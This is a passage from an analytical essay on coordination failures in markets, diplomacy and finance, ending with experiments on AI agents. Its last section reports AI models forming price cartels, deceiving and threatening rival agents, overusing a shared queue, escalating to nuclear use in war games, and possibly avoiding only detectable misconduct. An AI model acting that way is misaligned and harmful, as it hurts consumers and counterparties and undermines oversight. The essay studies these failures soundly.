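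Writing before Sarao confessed, Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. His orders sat several steps away from the current price, and on the days they studied, orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some programs watched such orders anyway. Sarao's confession is good evidence that he spoofed, but only weak evidence that his spoofing caused the crash, especially since he spoofed on many other days without setting one off.

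Another explanation concerns the links between markets. If E-minis become cheaper than the matching shares, traders normally buy the E-minis and sell the shares until the prices agree. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers what it calls "suggestive" evidence that this trade broke down and left the large seller dependent on buyers in one market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen puts the seller's cost at between $99 million and $230 million and says the true cause of the crash is still unknown.

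The best-supported explanation combines a careless order, few willing buyers, and programs that responded to each other's trades. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of these factors to see whether it was necessary, and outside researchers don't have the trading programs' code. If experts still disagree about an event with a record of every trade, a failure among AI agents that leave no shared record may be much harder to explain.

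### Crashes too fast to see

In their 2013 paper *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for events much shorter than the flash crash, which lasted long enough for people to notice. They counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. Between January 2006 and February 2011 they found 18,520 crashes and spikes across the American market, or about 14 per trading day.

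Events shorter than about a second were far more common than longer ones, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. Johnson and colleagues noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that the king is in check. They concluded that below roughly this limit, people no longer take part and the market consists of many programs competing with each other.

However, a single large order can also cause a sudden price jump by using up ten levels of offers in a row. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined similar events in 2012 and attributed them largely to the rules for American share trading, which let a firm sweep through the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices on others. The count shows that very fast price jumps were common, but not how many came from programs setting each other off.

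### Knight Capital's forgotten server

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on seven of its servers but missed the eighth. On that server, an instruction meant for the new software triggered an old function the firm no longer used, which kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. The function turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

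Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, engineers removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too. Exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Knight needed an emergency investment to survive and merged with a rival the next year.

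This was one firm's failure. The other programs in the market did what their owners wanted, and some of them made money from Knight's mistake. Better checks inside Knight, such as a limit on how much a server could spend, could have prevented most of the loss. It resembles a single-agent alignment failure in AI, since a system did something its owner never intended. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, most of the programs seem to have worked as designed, so correcting any one of them might not have prevented the crash.

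### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after shares fell by more than a fifth in a day the previous October. The pause is meant to give people time to find out what is happening and decide what shares are worth.

The five-second pause of 2010 is the most famous success, although its effect is uncertain. CME Group (2010) credits it with letting buyers return, and points out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such device, kept dropping. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard. Aldrich and colleagues offer another explanation. Price reports for a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reports began to be labeled as late. Traders may have returned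 because they could trust the data again.

Regulators soon added circuit breakers for single stocks, which at first halted trading for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, limit up-limit down replaced them. This system sets a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes and blocks trades outside that band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

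Breakers have caused trouble in several ways:

- **They can go off too easily.** On 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.54% halted the whole American market, because the trigger was a fixed number of points and the index had grown. SEC staff found little sign of the kind of shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.
- **They can hide the prices that other traders need.** On 24 August 2015 the E-mini hit a 5% limit and stopped trading for the five minutes before the stock market opened, as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* describes. After the opening, the new system halted stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times in a day. With many shares halted, traders couldn't tell what the funds holding them were worth, and some funds fell much further than their contents.
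- **They can attract the fall they are meant to stop.** In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause when shares fell by 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. Once the first pause ended, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do so before the closure. The market closed early on two of its first four trading days under the system, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then dropped the scheme.

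In October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% in early Asian trading. The Bank for International Settlements found that a pause in currency futures trading probably worsened the fall, because banks' programs relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them.

The largest test of market-wide circuit breakers came in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic set off four trading halts in ten days. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm trading. The exchanges were judging their own rules, and shares kept falling for several days after the last halt. But the bad news was real, and a circuit breaker is only supposed to keep the market orderly while investors absorb it.

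### Programs that learned not to compete

Collusion between pricing programs is harder to notice than a market crash, which exchanges can see as it happens. For a long time, economists doubted that programs could collude without help. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this with simulated firms whose pricing programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error.

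Each program chose among 15 prices, knowing only what both firms had charged in the previous round. It kept a table with an estimate of how much each price would earn, now and later, after each possible pair of previous prices. After every round it revised one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *α* is how far one round shifts the estimate, and *δ* is how much weight future profit gets. With made-up numbers, let *α* be 0.1, *δ* be 0.95 and the old estimate be 10. If a high price earns 1 and leaves the firm in a position also worth 10, the estimate for that price rises to 10.05. If a price cut earns 1.5 but starts a price war, leaving the firm in a position worth 8, the estimate for cutting falls to 9.91. The program can therefore learn that cutting prices is less profitable in the long run, even though the cut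 earned more at first.

The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In the main set-up with two firms, their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. With three firms the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. To see what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The first program usually lost more from this punishment than it had gained from the cut. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

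The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which makes the result less worrying for real shops. A firm that changed its prices once an hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, but it could train its program in a simulation first.

Researchers also disagree about why such programs collude. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggesting that the programs don't experiment enough, and that forcing them to try more prices pushes prices down. Other studies find that a program can stop trying an aggressive strategy after a few unlucky results and never learn that it would have been profitable. Better AI may compete harder if high prices come from poor learning like this, but it may collude more effectively if they come from programs punishing rivals that cut prices. Language-model agents have already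 kept prices high in experiments.

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, which gave Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu detailed data from 2016 to 2018, around the time pricing software became widely available. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations where at least two of three things changed abruptly at about the same time: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival.

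In the first version of the study, from 2020, margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but did not rise at adopting stations without competitors. Where there were two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, which fits the programs slowly learning to stop undercutting each other. The results in the version published in 2024 show the same pattern.

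That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations understand their customers, because stations without rivals should then have gained too. Stations might have adopted the software because they expected margins to rise, so the researchers used adoption by each brand's other stations to predict which stations would adopt for reasons unrelated to those expectations. The study's weakest point is that the researchers inferred adoption from stations' behaviour. They also couldn't see inside the software, so they couldn't check whether it punished price cuts as Calvano's programs did.

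### What competition law covers

American and European competition law mainly forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. A firm that keeps its price high because it expects its rival to do the same usually breaks no law. Two programs that separately learn to keep prices high, as in Calvano's simulations, may therefore affect prices as a cartel does without making an illegal agreement.

So far, authorities have focused on cases where rivals share software or data. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used private information from competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and to stop using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. That August, a federal appeals court had ruled in a case about Las Vegas hotels that competitors do not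 break the law merely by each buying the same pricing software.

States have gone further. New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into following its recommendations, and makes such cases easier to bring. Neither law does much about separate programs that learn to keep prices high by responding to each other's prices. Regulators could test whether the software punishes price cuts, but they would need access to it, and they would have to decide whether a firm is at fault for behavior its program learned without being instructed to.

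### What could be undone

An essay from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, treats the flash crash as a precedent for dangerous interactions between AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. Roughly that much market value disappeared for a few minutes, and nearly all of it came back. Some people lost money, including the fund company that had started the sale, but the lasting damage was far smaller than $1 trillion.

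The damage stayed small partly because trading ran through a few exchanges that could halt it, cancel trades, and use their records to show who owed what. Investors also had some idea of what the shares were worth, so they had a reason to return. The losses were in money, which a firm can repay or a court can award. Even so, recovery was not automatic. Most of Knight's trades stood, and drivers who overpaid for petrol had no list of bad transactions to support a claim.

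Some uses of AI agents share these features. A company can reverse a mistaken refund, restore a deleted file from a backup or switch off an agent that is ordering too much stock. Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing lessons from financial regulation. Spending limits, shared logs and automatic pauses would suit such uses well.

The SIPRI essay describes other scenarios where these tools would help much less. Agents running a laboratory might misunderstand each other about safety procedures and release a dangerous pathogen. Agents handling government services might disclose private records, which nobody can make secret again. If two states used agents to attack and defend computer networks, each side might learn that aggression works, and no exchange would have the authority to stop both. Pausing only one side's agents could leave that side exposed.

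Exchanges could also learn from failure. They introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash and single-stock breakers after the 2010 crash, then revised both when they worked badly. AI agents in a pathogen laboratory would need safeguards before the first serious accident.

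## Why did institutions fail when they were needed?

Safeguards against disaster existed in 1914, 1935 and 2008, but they failed for different reasons. In 1914 some of the leaders who could have prevented a European war chose to risk one. The League of Nations had the time and the legal authority to stop Italy in 1935, but its strongest members were unwilling to make full use of either. Before 2008, financial supervisors checked banks one at a time and missed the danger in the links between them.

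Some researchers fear that AI could cause a slower failure, in which governments stop serving people because they no longer need them. The record of oil-rich states gives this fear some support, mainly for countries that are already authoritarian.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. The great powers had two ways to keep the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia from spreading. One was to hold a conference, as they had in London during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. The other was a pair of alliances meant to deter attacks on their members, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France and Russia on the other. International School History's *World War One* explains that Britain's agreements with France and Russia promised consultation and diplomatic support but did not bind it to fight, so German leaders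 could hope it would stay out.

The conference never met because Germany, which had promised to back Austria-Hungary, rejected a British proposal for talks in late July. The alliances then helped spread the war they were supposed to deter. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia ordered full mobilisation to support Serbia two days later, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

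Military plans made the escalation of 1914 harder to stop. Russian generals warned the Tsar that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. Germany's only up-to-date plan was to defeat France first by marching through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia. On 1 August the Kaiser heard, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a move. The general in charge of the railways later insisted that he could have done it.

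The historian A.J.P. Taylor called the outbreak of the First World War "war by timetable". In his account, which RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) summarises, politicians had little left to decide once the mobilisation orders had gone out. Other historians believe that leaders knew what they were risking. Fritz Fischer revived the case for German guilt in the 1960s, and Konrad Jarausch described a calculated risk that went wrong, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. According to 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, some statesmen sought mediation until the last moment, while others worked for a local war and accepted that it might become a European one.

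The order of events also counts against the strongest version of Taylor's argument. Mulligan (2016), in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, writes that in the last days before the war governments gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden strike to look like the defender. Russia's mobilisation helped German leaders win over socialists at home. Leaders who were simply following timetables would not have given up that advantage.

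But governments may also have felt hurried because, as *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues, Europeans wrongly believed that attackers would have the advantage and win quickly. A government that believes this will want plans it can carry out fast, and will fear a rival's head start. If Van Evera is right, the timetables were partly a result of this mistake.

Military plans probably shortened the time for diplomacy in 1914 without making war unavoidable. Armies that use AI in their planning could easily repeat Moltke's part of the problem, where a leader wants to stop but nobody has prepared a way to do so. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Barbara Tuchman's popular account of the inflexible timetables mistaken, but says it proved valuable during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

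### The League of Nations and Italy

Members of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, promised to treat an illegal war against one member as an act of war against them all, and to cut off trade with the attacker immediately. On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. The League ruled within days that Italy had broken its promise. In November about fifty countries stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods, and selling it arms and some raw materials.

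The League's sanctions against Italy failed because they left out oil, which the Italian army needed and Italy had to import, and because Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December 1935, newspapers revealed that the British and French foreign ministers had drafted a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Public anger killed the plan, but the League never added oil to the sanctions. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

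Most League members joined the sanctions against Italy and bore the cost, so free riding explains little of why the sanctions failed. Britain and France held back from stronger measures because they wanted Italy's help against Germany, and the British navy feared losing ships it might need against Japan. Ethiopia fell, and Italy moved closer to Germany anyway.

Historians still disagree about whether an oil embargo would have worked. The League's experts estimated in February 1936 that it could take effect in about three and a half months, but only if the United States, which was not a member, limited its sales. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an interpreter's memoirs and Mussolini may have exaggerated how close the League came to stopping him. It is also unclear whether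 he would have attacked the British fleet, as he hinted at the time.

Nobody doubted that Italy had invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but Britain and France, the countries able to punish it, wanted it as an ally against Germany. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way even if inspectors caught every violation.

### Sound banks in an unsound system

Before 2008, the main safeguard against bank failures was capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International rules required each bank to hold capital in proportion to the risk of its own assets, and many banks met this requirement until shortly before they failed. In July 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock raised its dividend because it appeared to have spare capital under new rules, but in September its customers were queuing to withdraw their money.

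The rules did not account for many banks selling at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten banks each own securities worth 100 and must hold capital worth 8% of their assets. Each starts with capital of 8. If prices fall by 2%, each has securities worth 98 and capital of 6. To get back to 8%, a bank must shrink its holdings to 75, so it sells 23. One bank can do this without much trouble. But if all ten sell at once and prices fall by another 5%, each loses nearly 4 on the securities it kept and is close to ruin, with capital of little more than 2, even though it obeyed the rule.

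Several large banks also had a hidden connection through AIG, the American company that insured them against losses on mortgage securities. Each bank looked safe on paper, but AIG couldn't pay them all, and the American government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Several agencies supervised parts of the American financial system, but none was responsible for monitoring the whole.

The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis split over its causes in 2011. The majority called the crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and risk management. Three dissenting members argued that countries with very different rules had housing bubbles too, and a fourth blamed American housing policy. Economists also dispute whether the Federal Reserve had the legal authority to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose collapse turned the crisis into a panic.

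*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, lists 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, or about three a year, including some borderline cases. Most countries have had at least one, and Argentina has had four. The table shows the cost of the median crisis.

| | High-income countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost to the government (% of GDP) | 6.7 | 7.5 |
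| Lost output over four years (% of one year's GDP) | 31.8 | 10.8 |
| Bad loans at their peak (% of all loans) | 11 | 30 |

In high-income countries, the median loss of output equals producing 8% less than expected in each of the four years. Laeven and Valencia caution that other shocks cause part of these losses. The figures also depend on how economists estimate what the economy would have produced without the crisis, and a boom beforehand can make that estimate too high.

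The count is less useful as a base rate for coordination failures. Crises come in waves, so the crises that hit dozens of countries around 2008 were not independent failures. Many crises also start outside the banks. Most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in this update followed shocks such as the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014.

The database also leaves out disasters that governments prevented. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, nearly a quarter of its deposits, partly because moving money online is easy. The American government guaranteed the deposits, the Federal Reserve offered cheap loans to similar banks, and the run did not become a systemic crisis. Laeven and Valencia also partly credit the reforms made after 2008 for the absence of a wave of banking crises during the pandemic. Those reforms required banks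 to build up extra capital in good years to use in bad ones, which makes them less likely to all have to sell assets at once.

### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail no matter how careful their operators are. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

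Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly with little slack, so operators can't pause to work out what is wrong. He believed that systems with both properties put impossible demands on management, because complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. Extra safety devices may not help much, because they add more parts that can interact.

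A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. On American aircraft carriers, crews landed jets on a moving deck with few serious accidents. Even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger. When things got busy, officers deferred to whoever knew most. Crews trained constantly, and people who reported their own mistakes could expect praise.

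The two sides are hard to test against each other. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not show that careless ones lacked the same habits. A good record can also be luck. A plant with nearly a 10% chance of a serious accident each year still has about a one in twenty chance of running for 30 years without one. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a safe system has not yet run long enough, or was not so tightly coupled after all.

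Perrow's theory would have better support if accident rates in complex, tightly coupled systems stopped falling however much operators spent on safety, and if investigators kept finding combinations of faults that nobody had foreseen. The Berkeley group's view would have support if similar plants had lastingly different safety records, and if plants that adopted the carriers' habits clearly improved. Scott Sagan studied the history of American nuclear weapons, which includes many near misses, and found that it supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group. But Perrow also counted aircraft among his complex, tightly coupled systems, and flying has become far safer since he wrote. He later accepted that several famous disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal, came from ordinary negligence.

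Perrow's theory fits 2008 best. Banks were linked by securities that few people understood, and many relied on loans they had to renew every day. The theory fits 1914 only in part, because the mobilisations were tightly coupled but their consequences were not especially hard to foresee. It hardly applies to the League, which had seven months to act and knew what Italy was doing.

For AI, Perrow's most useful advice is to leave slack between systems, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash. Developers may find that slack hard to maintain. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* suggests that tight coupling tends to spread, because engineers often fix the problems it causes by coupling systems more tightly. The carriers' habits may suit a single AI company, but they would be harder to use among AI agents with rival owners, because everyone on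 a carrier answers to one captain and wants the jet to land.

### What if governments no longer need people?

Institutions can also fail without an identifiable crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments and markets partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI takes over this work, that reason disappears, and votes and purchases may lose their influence too.

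A ruler who cares only about revenue and takes half of what people produce would build a school that costs 10 and raises output by 30, because the ruler gets 15 back. If machines do most of the work and the school raises output by only 4, the ruler gets 2 back and doesn't build it. Voters could still demand the school, but they could no longer count on the ruler's self-interest to provide it.

History gives this argument some support. Being needed seems to help people gain power, though it is neither necessary nor enough. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writes that rich countries built welfare states to head off the threat of socialist revolution after industrialisation. He expects elites to have less reason for such concessions if AI ends their dependence on workers. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women, just after it had needed them to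 fight and make weapons. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war, and the Tsar's conscripts got little say in how Russia was run.

### The evidence from oil states

States that rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, come closest to a test. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses them to make much the same argument as Kulveit and colleagues.

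The comparison with oil states is easy to overstate. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for schools, hospitals and public jobs. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies on the text their models process, wrongly cites both as oil states where most people live in abject poverty. Most of their citizens do lack the power to remove their rulers. Drago and Laine's comparison also includes Norway, which is rich and democratic.

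Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil keeps countries from becoming democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Following the same countries over time guards against mistaking other differences between countries for the effect of oil.

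Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so at more than twice the rate. When Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers, the gap was fivefold. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had been reassured by slight democratic gains in oil states, when other countries had made much larger gains over the same period.

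Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, since oil revenue can hardly free a government from its people before the government receives it. The political scientist Ranjit Lall also found support for them in 2017 after filling in the missing data. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 29 studies that found a lasting negative effect of oil on democracy, but he is defending his own position, and others are less sure. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a curse in 100 developing countries when they did not account for earlier institutions that favour democracy, which suggests that those institutions may explain part of the pattern. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

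The best-supported finding is that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Ross acknowledges that the results for existing democracies are mixed, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that the money has not transformed politics there as the theory predicts, although a few years is a short test.

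If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it is more likely to keep an autocrat in power than to turn a democracy into an autocracy. But oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could replace many of them, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

Who receives the money also matters. *Position* recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. But a government that depended on such a tax would be in the situation that Andersen and Ross found dangerous. A law that paid the money directly to citizens might help, as long as citizens could still enforce it.

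### Replies to the argument

The most detailed critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People who own companies and land would still receive the profits when wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. If developers had solved alignment, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. A small elite with extreme power is therefore the more likely result. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but everyone outside the elite could still lose power. Owners also depend on governments to protect their property, and a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do so.

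The same reply points out that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and suggests leaving much of the work until later. The banking reforms after 2008 show that governments can learn from a failure, but those governments acted after an obvious crisis, while voters could still punish them. Slow disempowerment might never produce an obvious crisis while voters still have that power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have during earlier technological changes. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of disaster in which nobody resists. But strikes and mutinies worked because employers needed the strikers and rulers needed the soldiers. Resistance is therefore most likely to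 succeed early, while employers and rulers still need people's work.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post (2025) about the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether losing power must be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them continued to live well while most other people gained. This is a real precedent, but the outcome depended on who took over. British landowners lost power slowly and kept their houses and votes, while the people who took power in Russia in 1917 let landowners keep neither. Carvalho's closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies by colonisers, who often wanted the land more than the people living on it.

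## Do AI agents repeat the failures of people and firms?

AI agents repeat many of these failures. In experiments they have flooded shared systems, fixed prices, threatened rivals and escalated crises, often without anyone telling them to. But results vary widely between models. One version of Anthropic's Claude proposed or joined a cartel in every game it played against other models, and its successor, tested two months later, refused every time. Firms rarely change that fast, so findings about AI agents go out of date much sooner than findings about cartels or arms races.

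History helps least with the risks from AI agents that have no close human parallel. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model and make the same mistake at the same moment, and a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member passes its safety tests.

### A fished-out lake and a nuclear crisis

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of five language-model agents fish a simulated lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and after each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 15, 25 remain and double to 50, so the same catch would empty the lake in the second month.

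Most of the 15 models in the study ruined the lake or a similar shared resource. Even the best model kept its resources going for a simulated year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Ostrom's villagers also did better when they could meet and make rules. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

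Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that newer agents can still overuse a shared resource. In one experiment, Claude agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. An extra request took an agent almost no effort but made the queue worse for everyone, much like an extra cow on Hardin's pasture. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but expects this to work only if the agents are inclined to cooperate.

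A simulated war is a harder test because each player has to judge what its opponent intends. Early in 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

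People have also used nuclear weapons in war games, where players know that nobody will die. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange. It is therefore fairer to compare the models with human players than with real leaders, who look far less reckless because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to older language models. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models chose.

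Payne's games also included random accidents that made some actions more violent than the model had intended, and there were only 21 games. They are a good reason not to let these models make such decisions, but they are weaker evidence about a crisis in which AI only advises leaders, because a leader could reject the advice.

### Cartels among vending machines

Calvano's pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high, but language models start with information about cartels from their training data. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no channel, they matched each other's public prices exactly. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices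 alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same if they were competing hard. Competition would, however, push the price down towards 10.

The company Andon Labs tests AI systems by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 to start a simulated vending machine business and is scored on its bank balance after a year. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

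*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes a July arena game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but management never intervened.

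A cartel like this is hard to sustain. Suppose three machines serve 90 customers a day, who buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 drinks and earns $19.50. If one machine cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 drinks and earns $57.60, until the others respond. Human cartels have the same problem and also try to solve it with threats. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against agents that did not keep to an agreed price. It told one rival that its own side had "far deeper reserves".

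Earlier Claude models behaved worse. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and overcharged competitors who were desperate for stock. The table shows how often later models colluded in Andon Labs' tests.

| Claude model | Published (2026) | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | June | Cartels in 4 of 12 business simulations |
| Fable 5 | June | Cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations |
| Opus 5 | September | Proposed or joined cartels in 6 of 6 arena games |
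| Opus 5.5 | September | Never colluded; rejected the idea about 30 times |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used other simulations as well as the arena. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

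In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". It identified the setting as a simulation and sometimes used this as an excuse. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, which would be worrying, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

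### What Anthropic changed in training

People usually form cartels because they expect to profit and not get caught, but Anthropic traced some of its models' misconduct to their training. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the safety report Anthropic published with that model, quotes the company's finding that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore dropped that training for Opus 4.8.

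Opus 4.8 behaved better in Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7 but was easier to cheat. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Training that makes an agent harder to cheat may therefore also teach it to cheat others.

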